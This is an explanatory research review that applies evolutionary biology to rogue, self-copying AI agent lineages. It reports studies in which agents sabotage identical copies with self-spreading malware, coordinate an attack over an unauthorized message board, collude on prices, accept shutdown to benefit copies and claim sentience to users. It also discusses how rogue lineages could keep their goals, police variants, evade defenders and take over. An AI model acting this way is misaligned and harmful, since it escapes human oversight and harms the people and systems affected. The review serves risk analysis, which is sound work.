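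Another experiment imitated a large network in which agents meet briefly in pairs. After each meeting, an agent kept only what it had written in its files. If an idea is passed on in a share p of meetings, it spreads exponentially when each holder meets more than about 1/p other agents. For ideas that called for a specific action, p was 55% when the holder had stored the idea in its file of standing instructions and 17% when it had stored the idea elsewhere. The thresholds were therefore about two and six meetings, respectively. When the idea was stored elsewhere, most failures occurred because the holder never shared the idea.

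An idea could keep spreading after its content had changed. One began as an argument that AI agents depended on American technological dominance and ended as a remark that they depended on a common type of processor and operating system. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only the practice of acknowledging each new agent. The share of successful meetings did not fall as the original message faded, so the tendency to pass something on survived without the original message. When agents passed texts on word for word, the content changed much less.

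The agents' circumstances strongly affected whether they adopted an idea. Idle agents adopted ideas more readily than agents with work to do, partly because busy agents forgot to pass the ideas on. A brief warning made agents almost completely immune, and warned agents often persuaded the others to drop the idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every idea tested on it in this setting, but GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so greater ability did not reliably protect a model. A rogue agent busy pursuing a definite goal might be fairly hard to convert, though it would have no developer to warn it.

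An agent's susceptibility to an idea may also depend on whether the idea is proposed to it or is already part of work it takes over. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents took harmful actions in at most 5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they inherited work in which harmful conduct had already begun.

### Agent communities outside the laboratory

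Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any had been very successful. The researchers' own ideas also failed to spread through posts on a local imitation of the site. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the ideas' influence.

Agents on Moltbook influence one another in other ways. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month. The agents adopted the customs of particular communities, posted more after receiving many upvotes, and drifted away from the personas they had declared. These are changes in what agents write, and may not reflect changes in their final goals. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites research in which active agents became almost fully connected within a day but replied to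 each other much less than people do on human platforms. Many of those connections may therefore do little to spread an idea.

Agents can also work together without changing each other's final goals. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the Hugging Face attack, but this coordination does not show that any of them adopted a new final goal.

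### Chatbot personas that users spread

In the best-known reports of self-spreading AI personas, human users of chatbots spread the text. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes personas that talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and encouraged users to promote them. Users posted manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and shared short texts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise around the start of April, mostly involving OpenAI's GPT-4o. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI retired that model, but OpenAI brought it back within days after users campaigned for its return.

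Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit by hand and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. These numbers do not measure transmissibility, because Lopez did not count how many people saw a text and ignored it. Lopez also looked for people who had posted publicly, so personas that never led anyone to post would be missing from the collection.

Lopez called a persona parasitic if it both spread and harmed its user, and thought most of them met this description. Some readers objected that users might be acting out of misguided kindness toward what they took to be sentient beings, or that the chatbots were reflecting the users' own ideas. *Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites would predict, including how the route of transmission affects harm. In biology, a parasite that passes only from parent to offspring cannot last if it stops its host from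 reproducing, but one that moves between unrelated hosts can do more harm and still spread. A persona that reached new users through public posts would likewise not depend on the well-being of its first user.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations themselves more systematically, analyzing 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. This figure is not an estimate for chatbot users in general, because all 19 people had reported harm. The study also did not measure whether personas spread to anyone else.

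### Whether agents copy ideas or reconstruct them

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people seldom copy ideas in the way memetics requires. His chapter *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) argues that one item can cause another that resembles it without the second inheriting its form from the first. One person's laugh can set off a similar laugh in someone else, for instance, but the second person already knew how to laugh. *The Trouble with Memes* similarly argues that faithful transmission is the exception in human culture. If listeners reconstruct most ideas from what they already know, an idea may become common because many minds tend to reconstruct it in the same way, and competition between copies explains little.

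AI agents can copy a text exactly, so the simplest form of this objection doesn't apply to them. But some similarities between their ideas do seem to come from reconstruction. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that the most successful texts often dealt with consciousness and persistence. These themes appeared in 99% of the successful texts, but also in 96% of new texts that the same model wrote before any selection, so most of the pattern comes from the model's own habits. Lopez likewise thought that the main themes of the spiral personas had usually arisen independently in separate conversations.

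Agents can also copy a text exactly without copying the goal exactly. Haiku 4.5 often acted on texts that Sonnet 4.6 rejected, because the two models' training led them to respond differently to the same words. Sperber's objection is therefore strongest for a mixed population of models. Agents descended from a single escaped model would tend to interpret a text the same way, so verbatim copying could come close to true inheritance.

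Agents running identical models would probably arrive at similar goals independently, which could make a goal seem to spread between agents more than it did. Researchers could test for this in a confined population by adding a harmless arbitrary detail, such as a random number, to one agent's statement of its goal. Other agents would probably repeat the number if they had copied the statement, but not if they had come up with the goal themselves.

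## Cooperation and conflict among identical copies

Agents running the same model may develop the same goals and still compete for the same machine. For example, a theorem-proving agent could spend an hour either repairing another agent's installation or setting up a copy of itself. If it does the repair, it makes one fewer copy, so selection might remove the habit of repairing others, depending on which agents get the repairs.

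### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favors a trait that lowers its holder's reproduction but raises someone else's. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, derive the result from the Price equation. Suppose agents interact in pairs. A helper gives up c successors, and its partner gains b. Each agent's number of successors is then

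w = baseline − c × p + b × p′

where p is 1 if the agent is a helper and 0 if it is not, and p′ is the same for its partner. If copies always inherit their parent's type, the Price equation gives

change in the helpers' share = (rb − c) × Var(p) ÷ w̄

where r = Cov(p′, p) ÷ Var(p)

A variance is never negative, so helpers become more common whenever rb is greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, and r is the *relatedness* between partners. With only two types, it can be written as a comparison with the population average:

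r = (q − h) ÷ (1 − h)

The variable q is the chance that an agent helped by a helper is itself a helper, and h is the share of helpers in the whole population. If 10% of all agents are helpers, but 55% of the agents they repair are helpers, r is 0.45 ÷ 0.9, or one half. Selection then favors a repair that leaves the helper with one fewer copy only if the recipient gains more than two. If helpers choose recipients at random, q equals h and r is zero, so selection doesn't favor the repair however many copies the recipient gains.

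Suppose several lineages share the available hardware, and the agents of one lineage help only their own copies, all of which inherit this habit. Then q and r are both 1, however small the lineage's share of the population, so selection favors any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper.

If that lineage is the only one, every agent is a helper, so h is also 1 and the formula for r becomes zero divided by zero. The variance is zero too. The rule doesn't apply until a variant appears, and until then the helpers' share stays at 100% whether helping is useful or wasteful.

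Suppose one copy in a thousand then stops repairing others but still accepts repairs. Its weights and all its other instructions may match the rest of the lineage, but this similarity doesn't count toward relatedness (r). As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* points out, altruism loses out if the individuals it benefits are not altruists themselves, even when they are otherwise very similar. If helpers repair any member of the lineage, r is about zero and the variant spreads. Helpers could prevent this by checking that a recipient's instructions still include helping, unless the variant had learned to fake the check.

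The derivation assumes that costs and benefits add up. Okasha and Martens also consider pairs in which two helpers each gain an extra D. Two agents could gain this way if together they could run a model too large for either one's machine. With b = 2, c = 1, D = 1 and r = 0.2, helping spreads only if more than half of the population already helps. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) writes that biologists agree the classical rule works when effects add up, but disagree widely about how general it is beyond that. Van Veelen proposes a family of rules with additional terms for more complicated effects.

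### When relatives are also rivals

Copies that stay near their parents will often have relatives as neighbors and compete with them for space. Having relatives nearby would seem to favor indiscriminate help between neighbors, while the competition works against it. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculated how the two effects balance.

Imagine many separate networks with room for N agents each. Every agent makes a large number of copies and then shuts down. Each copy stays on its home network with probability s or moves to a distant one, and the copies on each network then compete for its N places. A helper gives up c copies, and its network, including the helper, gains b in total. If R is the helper's average relatedness to the copies made on its network, the effect on the spread of helping is

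−c + bR − s²(b − c)R

The last term is the effect of competition. The extra copies stay with probability s, and the copies they displace are also locals with probability s.

Suppose each network holds five agents and 90% of copies stay, which makes R about 0.57. A helper gives up one copy so that its network gains four. The first two terms come to +1.27, but competition subtracts 1.38, so selection works against helping. Taylor proved that for any network size and any rate of movement, helping spreads only if b is greater than N × c, meaning that the helper's own share of the benefit must exceed its cost. Here b would have to be more than five, just as it would if every copy moved away and neighbors were unrelated.

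*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule still holds here if relatedness is measured against local competitors instead of the whole population. An agent gains no evolutionary advantage from helping a relative if the help only displaces another relative.

Whitlock (2011) emphasizes that the exact cancellation needs restrictive conditions. Taylor noted that altruism can evolve if individuals help each other just before they disperse. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (Kanwal and Gardner, 2022) models individuals that are more likely to leave crowded places. If they do this optimally, all the additional survivors produced by altruism move away, and the extra competition between relatives disappears. The remaining obstacle to altruism is the risk of dying during dispersal. Simulations of 25 populations, each with 50,000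 breeding individuals, agreed with this analysis.

Rogue agents might escape the cancellation in this way, because a copy whose home network was full could look for a machine anywhere on the internet. But if a lineage already occupied every machine it could use, extra copies could only displace its own members.

### Selection within and between groups

Biologists also analyze cooperation by dividing selection into a part within groups and a part between them, an approach called *multilevel selection*. *The Price Equation Program* writes the two-level Price equation in essentially this form:

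change in the helpers' share = Cov(W, P) + average of (W × ΔP)

P is the share of helpers in a group, W is the group's growth relative to the average group, and ΔP is the change in P within the group. The covariance is positive if groups with more helpers grow faster. The second term is negative if helpers become a smaller share of their own groups.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 agents. An agent that neither gives nor receives help leaves one successor. Each helper gives up one successor so that its group gains five, shared equally among all its members.

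| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Successors per helper | 4 | 1 | |
| Successors per selfish agent | 5 | 2 | |
| Helpers afterwards | 320 of 420 (76%) | 20 of 180 (11%) | 340 of 600 (57%) |

Helpers' overall share rises even though selfish agents gain share within both groups, because the group with more helpers grows much faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Researchers have examined it in experiments with engineered microbes, according to *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats*. In the equation, selection between groups adds 12 percentage points to the helpers' share and selection within groups subtracts 5.3, for a net gain of 6.7.

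Hamilton's rule gives the same total. The benefit here is shared by the whole group, so relatedness has to include the helper itself, a measure that *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* calls "whole-group" relatedness. A randomly chosen member of a helper's group is a helper 68% of the time, compared with 32% for a selfish agent's group, so R is 0.36. With b = 5 and c = 1, Rb − c is 0.8. Multiplying by the variance, 0.25, and dividing by the average number of successors, 3, gives 6.7 percentage points again. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* shows why the two methods match:

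Rb − c = (b − c)R − c(1 − R)

The first term on the right is selection between groups and the second is selection within them.

If the groups in this example never mix, the helpers' share peaks at about 64% after three rounds and then falls, because by then almost every agent belongs to group 1, where selfish agents are still gaining. Helpers can keep their advantage if new groups keep forming with very different proportions of helpers. In the extreme case, a single agent founds a group by copying itself exactly, and there is no selection within the group until a variant arises. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that groups will look designed for their own success only if clonal reproduction, suppression of internal competition or something similar almost completely eliminates selection within them.

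The two methods give the same result for how much a trait spreads when they describe the same population and count the same effects on reproduction, but they may suggest different causes. For example, if fast and slow copiers happened to live in separate data centers and never interacted, the two-level equation would attribute the fast copiers' success to selection between groups, even though no group had affected any agent's success. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies, 68 of which discussed whether the approaches were equivalent. Of those 68, three rejected equivalence, 12 accepted it without reservation, and 53 took qualified positions, for instance that the mathematics was equivalent but the explanations were not.

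### The same weights with different aims

Hamilton's rule predicts which traits will spread over generations, but how two copies will treat each other today depends on what each is trying to do. Two copies of a model may both have the goal "finish my task" or "keep myself running", but "my" and "myself" refer to something different for each copy. Philosophers call such goals *indexical*. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that copies with indexical goals would be entirely separate agents, and that one copy's success or failure would not matter to another.

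Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a test in which identical models received conflicting tasks. Researchers started three instances of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The instances did not know about each other at first. The researchers observed them for four hours at a time and ran 120 trials per model.

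In all the models tested, the instances quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked each other out of the shared machine, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own. Some of the malware they wrote copied itself.

Some trials ended when one instance won by force, and others when all but one gave up. In other trials, the instances worked out that they simply had conflicting instructions, agreed to a truce, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. Most trials with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one instance had first locked the others out. Several groups of Mythos 5 instances held a contest to see which language performed best. The instance working in Rust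 looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favor Rust, and the losers accepted the result.

The test shows that identical weights are not enough to prevent copies from fighting. The researchers created this conflict by giving instructions that could not all be carried out, so the test does not measure how often copies would fight without such instructions. A rogue agent could unintentionally cause similar conflicts by giving each of its copies a separate task.

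Copies with separate interests can also cooperate when it benefits them. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. But behaving alike can also harm the copies. In a repeated game that rewarded mutual cooperation, all the agents defected at the same time and lowered their total reward. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited job queue submitted 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. Copies in a lineage might obstruct each other in the same way if they all rushed to the same poorly defended servers.

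Observers often can't tell why copies cooperate. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent may help a copy because they share a goal or because it values the group for its own sake. If the copies' interests became opposed, only an agent that values the group for its own sake should keep helping.

To separate such motives, they put models in a simulated economy where each instance had to earn credits to avoid shutdown. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 extra credits for another instance described as its "continuation". It almost never did so when an otherwise identical description called the other instance its "fork". Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every other model, whether or not they were copies. When the researchers told it that they would run the scenario many times and score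 the model's average earnings, it began to favor its own copies. Perrault and Wilder caution that today's models readily change their behavior when the framing changes, so these results may not carry over to other settings.

Developers can also change how a model regards its copies. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues expressed no preferences about copying or survival. Hao and Ho then asked each model whether an identical deployment elsewhere was the model itself, and whether the model would approve certain proposals.

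| What the model learned to regard as itself | Calls an identical deployment itself | Accepts shutdown and replacement by it | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | under 1% | 47% | 15% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 53% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 43% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 24% |

The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and none could copy itself. But the training used only 1,200 dialogues for each self-conception, and copies of the retrained weights would inherit the effects. If their answers predict behavior, a little retraining could produce both agents that sacrifice themselves for their copies and agents that do not. A lineage containing both would have the heritable variation that Hamilton's rule requires.

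### Programs that evolved not to steal

Restraint can also evolve among programs that have no concept of a copy. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 random 32-byte programs in a modified version of the Z80 machine code described earlier. In each round, they paired the programs and gave each one 24 units of energy. Each instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy was more likely to execute the next one. To reproduce, a program had to overwrite its partner with its own code. It could also take energy from its partner, but it received only 80% of what the partner lost.

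The self-copying programs that evolved rarely stole, even when they were paired at random and had no memory of earlier partners. Random pairing makes relatedness roughly zero, so help to relatives cannot explain why theft was rare, and avoiding theft had to benefit the program itself. Programs that did not steal built up energy over many rounds, which let them run faster and sometimes overwrite a thief before it finished stealing. Thieves wasted energy that they and their partners needed to run their copying code.

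Stealing did not disappear completely, but in tests without mutation, thieves remained below 20% of the population. When Jha and colleagues made stealing easier to evolve and varied its efficiency from 25% to 95%, thieves made up 17–21% of the population on average, with no clear trend. When some locations supplied more energy than others, populations with random pairing collapsed into simpler programs with little energy, while populations in which programs met only their neighbors stayed complex and kept their energy.

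The researchers also let programs earn energy by doing arithmetic. Each partner earned more if both solved a joint problem than if both solved separate ones. But a program earned the most by solving its own problem while its partner solved the joint one. The programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem.

"Cooperation" has a narrow meaning in this experiment, since even the programs that did not steal reproduced by erasing their partners. The result also depended on the rules. Stealing became common in one version where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took a fixed 16 units. The programs could read and rewrite each other's code freely, whereas rogue agents would usually have to break into each other's machines first.

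Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to investigate why theft failed. Thieves took over when stolen energy counted immediately toward which partner was copied, but cooperators won when that choice depended on energy saved from earlier rounds. The researchers expected theft without any loss to lead to pure competition, but did not test it. Rogue agents might therefore evolve to leave each other alone if attacks usually damaged the captured machine or alerted its owner. An agent that could capture a rival's machine intact and immediately start copying itself from there would resemble the thieves that took over.

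## Keeping goals fixed across a lineage

An agent that decides what its copies will be like has a reason to give them its own goals. If a theorem-proving agent sets up a successor that prefers chess, the successor will spend its computing time on chess instead of proving theorems. Omohundro argues that the chess robot described earlier would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He expects almost all advanced AI systems to protect their goals from modification. If every agent in a lineage did so successfully, every copy would have its parent's goals, and selection within the lineage could not change them.

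Omohundro allows for exceptions, and some fit rogue agents well. A system that had become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote an advertiser's products. A defeated military system would accept changes that kept some of its original goals if the alternative was destruction. A rogue agent that could not pay next month's rent might face a similar choice, and the agents that accepted the change would be the ones still running.

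An agent may also fail to preserve a goal it wants to keep. When it retrains a copy, it cannot simply read the copy's new goals from billions of weights, so it has to judge them by the copy's behavior. Even an exact copy may not serve the original agent if their goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. For example, if the original's goal is to keep itself running, the copy's goal will be to keep the copy running.

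Agents also have an incentive to protect goals that favor replication. If a fault produced an agent that valued copies of itself for their own sake, that agent would guard its new goal as carefully as its parent had guarded the old one, so even if such changes were rare, they would seldom be reversed.

### Exact copying and the supply of variants

Suppose a lineage makes a million copies per generation, and a small fraction are variants whose changed goals give them a 10% advantage in copying. By the earlier calculation, about 18% of such variants start a lasting line in a population of stable size.

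| Chance that a copy is such a variant | New variants | Variants that start a lasting line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | One per 1,000 generations | One per 5,700 generations |
| 1 in 10 million | One per 10 generations | One per 57 generations |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 per generation | About 18 per generation |

A low error rate is not enough if the number of copies is very large. Cells in the human body divide about a trillion times a day, with roughly one error per billion letters of DNA copied. At these rates, every possible single-letter mutation occurs in a person's body hundreds of times a day, according to an estimate by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers quoted in *Individuals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018).

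Software can copy weights far more accurately than cells copy DNA, but agents with identical weights can still have different goals. For example, one agent might spend six months selling services and write in its notes that keeping customers comes first, while another with the same weights takes notes only about theorems. The two might use the same free server for different purposes, and the difference will persist if their copies inherit the notes.

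The number of variants in a lineage depends on whichever inherited part is copied least faithfully. If one copy in 10,000 inherits a note that changes its goals, a generation of a million copies will include a hundred variants, even if the weights are copied exactly. Starting every copy without notes would prevent this, but the copies would lose useful information, such as the notes that helped small models install themselves in Anthropic's tests. Their goals could also still change later through their own experience or messages from other agents.

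### How bodies and colonies suppress competition

A similar problem has arisen and been overcome several times in evolution. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described events in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit. Genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and insects formed colonies. Parts that multiplied at the expense of the whole could have undone any of these changes. Szathmáry writes in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015) that a transition succeeds only if the larger unit somehow constrains evolution among its parts.

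Godfrey-Smith calls this effect *de-Darwinization*. The parts lose some of the features that allow significant evolution. The cells of a human body, like those of the worker ant described earlier, remain a Darwinian population, but evolution among them has little long-term effect.

One cause is the *bottleneck* at the start of life. Most animals grow from a single cell, so all their cells begin with nearly the same genes, leaving few heritable differences for selection to act on. Another cause is a separate *germ line*, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. A liver cell may outgrow its neighbors, but its descendants die with the body. Whether a cell contributes to the next generation depends mostly on where it is in the body. O'Connor (2012) notes in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that this lowers the cells' score on one of the scales described earlier,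 how much reproduction depends on intrinsic traits.

Genes within an animal can also compete. An animal usually carries two versions of each gene, and *meiosis*, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each version an equal chance of reaching the offspring. Some genes, called meiotic drive genes, get into more than half of the eggs or sperm. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, lists the conflict these genes cause among several that had to be resolved before multicellular bodies could arise. Another was competition between the two parents' mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. This competition is prevented when offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent.

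Insect colonies rely partly on *policing*. Ant, bee and wasp workers that never mate can often still lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. In some species, workers stop one another from reproducing in this way. This keeps the colony more productive, and Bourke argues that such controls helped colonies grow large and complex.

Michod (2022) suggests that germ lines and policing among cells were the first functions that belonged to groups rather than to their members. Okasha (2005) explains how the measure of a group's success changes as the group becomes an individual in its own right. Early in this transition, a group does well if its members leave many offspring. By the end, it does well if it leaves many offspring groups, and its members matter only as far as they contribute to that.

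Biologists disagree about which of these mechanisms mattered most. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) point out that cells became permanently multicellular only in lineages where daughter cells stayed attached after division. Slime molds, whose separate cells gather into a group when conditions are harsh, never made the full transition, and cheats still exploit them. West and colleagues conclude that how a group forms has mattered more than active repression of competition.

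Bourke agrees that the first multicellular bodies had no such conflict, since a few cell divisions produce hardly any mutations. But mutations increase with the number of cells, so large bodies need ways to control them. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared species and found no significant link between a strict single-cell bottleneck and the number of cells or cell types, but species with a strict bottleneck tended to set aside their germ line early. The bottleneck might therefore allow complex bodies indirectly, by making an early germ line possible, though a correlation cannot establish this.

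The same sequence would probably apply to AI agents. A few hundred exact copies of one agent could do without policing for a long time, but a lineage that had made billions of copies would probably contain variants.

### Cancer as a failure of control

Cancer begins when mutations cause a line of cells to keep dividing. The line may evolve as it multiplies within the body, but it usually dies with its host. A bottleneck and a germ line keep most cancers out of the next generation, but they do not prevent cancers from arising.

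A few cancers outlive the animals in which they began. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes transmissible tumors in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several species of shellfish. The tumor cells move from one animal to another, and over many generations they have accumulated mutations and undergone natural selection. These tumors are now Darwinian populations in their own right.

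Transmissible cancers are rare, partly because tumor cells struggle to move to another animal and survive there. A variant in an AI lineage could spread much more easily, by sending its files over a network to any suitable machine and installing itself there, even on unfamiliar hardware. It also would not depend on a shared body whose death would kill it.

### Applying the same controls to AI agents

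A group of AI agents that wanted to keep its goals could imitate each of these mechanisms.

| In organisms | In a group of AI agents | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell bottleneck | Make every new agent from one verified master copy | A fault in the master reaches every later agent |
| Separate germ line | Let only certain machines make copies, while other agents work and then shut down | A working agent copies itself anyway |
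| Fair meiosis | Choose by lot whose improvements go into the next master | An agent finds a way to influence the draw |
| Policing | Have agents inspect one another and delete unauthorized copies | Variants learn to pass inspection |

Copying every agent directly from a master greatly reduces the number of changed goals, even if copying is imperfect. Suppose one copy in 10,000 has a changed goal that neither helps nor hinders copying. If agents copy one another until there are a million of them, doubling 20 times, the average agent is ten copyings away from the original, and about 1,000 agents have a changed goal. If copies of existing agents then replace the whole population 1,000 times, almost a tenth of the agents will have changed goals. If every agent instead comes directly from the master, only about 100 of the million have changed goals at any time. These changes don't accumulate,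 because no later agent descends from those 100.

The master must stay unchanged. Godfrey-Smith notes that a bottleneck lets one small mutation have many effects, because the whole body grows from the mutated cell. Similarly, anyone who altered the master, whether a human defender or a variant agent, would alter every agent made from it afterwards. Keeping several masters and comparing them would reduce this risk.

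Keeping working agents separate from copying machines would be harder than keeping body cells separate from the germ line. A liver cell contains nearly all of a person's genes but cannot grow into a new person, whereas a working agent that has the full weights and can run commands may be able to set up a copy without permission. The group could give its workers smaller models, or divide a model among several machines so that no single machine held all of it, as Zhou and Freeman did with their Android boxes. Either method would make the workers less capable or slower.

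Agents policing the lineage would have to act quickly. If an unauthorized variant doubled its numbers every generation, they would have to delete half of its copies each generation just to stop it from growing. This would be easiest while the variant was rare and ran on machines they could inspect. Checking weights and instructions against the master copy would catch altered files, but it would miss an agent whose goals had changed during a long task.

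### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a similar arrangement for software copies of human minds. A whole brain emulation is a program that imitates a brain closely enough to do a person's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

This readiness would make the group more productive. The group could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best copies and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

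The same practice would keep the group's motives stable. The group would exhaustively test one saved version, including by putting it through staged situations and examining its software directly. Every copy would start with the motives of the version that passed. Experience might gradually change a copy's values, so members would consent to being deleted after a limited time, before their values could change. The saved version is like a germ line, and the working copies are like a body that the group keeps replacing.

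Shulman gives several reasons why emulations might agree to this. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that people would survive if a machine destroyed their bodies and built functionally identical ones elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's saved state as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another. If A values its copies B and C equally, it is more likely to get what it wants when B and C also value each other equally.

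Competition would then spread these groups. Owners would make more emulations as long as each one earned more than its hardware cost, so wages would fall until they barely covered the hardware. At that point, even a modestly more productive lineage would outbid the rest for hardware. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market. A country could forbid them, but countries that allowed them might soon become much richer and stronger.

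Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. People who value their own lives would have a strong reason not to strike, but a superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and replace its members from saved copies.

Shared and stable motives could prevent war as well. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams. The teams could send only short, public messages, and regularly resetting the inspectors to their saved states would keep them from passing on secrets. If enough superorganisms joined, their treaties could produce a singleton, the single top-level power that Bostrom thought necessary to control evolution. Shulman therefore expects emulations to make a singleton easier to form. This increases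 the danger that a singleton with bad values will take control, but reduces the danger of endless competition.

In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from emulations to intelligent programs in general. Agents built on language models already work somewhat like the copies he describes. Their weights usually stay the same while they run, and each new session starts from the same state, apart from any stored notes. A rogue lineage could get much of the protection against changes in its goals by clearing those notes often.

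It would also need agents that accept being cleared or shut down, which not all models do. After Hao and Ho trained models to see themselves as their goal, the models were much more likely to accept replacement by an identical deployment, at least in their multiple-choice answers. So a lineage that began with the right self-conception might become a superorganism without having been selected for self-sacrifice.

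### Selection between lineages

Even if every lineage kept its goals fixed, selection would still act between lineages. Suppose there are 100 such lineages of equal size. Ninety-nine grow by 50% per generation, and the other, which has a goal that favors replication, grows by 60%. After about 142 generations, that lineage will make up 99% of all agents, though no agent has changed its goals.

How much this matters depends on how the rogue population began. If every agent descended from one escaped model with one set of instructions, there might be no differences between lineages for selection to act on. If hundreds of people released agents with different instructions, selection could start even without copying errors.

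Selection between lineages would also act on the controls. Suppose two lineages start at equal size. One doubles every generation, while the other gives up 5% of that growth rate to verify copies and police its members. If the controls bring no benefit, the lineage that uses them falls to 1% of the population after about 130 generations. But the controls might help their lineage, because uncontrolled variants could fight over machines or attract the attention of defenders. Bodies use resources to suppress tumors for a similar reason.

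*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment showing that selection between groups can overcome selection within them. Researchers grew mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 wells. Every two days they discarded 30 communities and started two new ones from each of the other 30. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community shown after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both colors persisted.

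The setup met conditions that rogue lineages might not. The wells kept the communities apart, each new community came from a single parent community, and half of all communities died in every round because of their overall makeup. Selection between groups would be weaker if agents moved freely between them or if groups rarely died out. Rainey himself is interested in whether humans and AI devices could evolve into a single unit if children inherited the contents of their parents' devices. He adds in his 2026 paper that AI lineages that replicated independently might develop interests opposed to those of their human partners. Policing, sanctions or the freedom to choose other partners would then be needed to keep the two aligned.

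Selection between lineages would end if one lineage eliminated or controlled the others. The winner might then keep its goals for a very long time. A treaty like the one Shulman describes could end selection earlier and preserve several sets of goals. Rogue agents would have difficulty arranging one, though, because a lineage hiding from human defenders would have to tell rival lineages' inspectors where its machines were.

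### Lineages that cannot change

A lineage that never changed its agents would also have trouble surviving. Defenders would patch the vulnerabilities it used, hosting companies would learn to recognize its accounts, and rivals would find cheaper ways to run their models. This is the main weakness in modeling rogue agents with Harris's locking condition, under which a program only ever makes exact copies.

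A lineage that could improve would soon overtake rivals that could not, even if it grew more slowly at first. Suppose an unchanging lineage has a logarithmic growth rate of 0.30 per generation, while a rival of equal size has a rate that starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.01 each generation. The rival catches up in the 21st generation and is about 1,400 times as large after 50.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised a related objection to Shulman. If a group makes all its workers from one central version and deletes them soon afterwards, it loses most of what they learn. Workers that adapt to different tasks may become impossible to merge into a single mind. The version with the best average performance might be much worse at each task than a specialist.

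Hanson also doubted that the benefits of shared values outweighed their drawbacks. Organisms and firms achieve close agreement on a small scale, but species and nations achieve much less. Property rights, contracts and trade let people with different values coordinate, and he thought emulations could use them too. He conceded that copies of one intensively trained worker would find it easier to share values, so groups might become somewhat larger than they are now.

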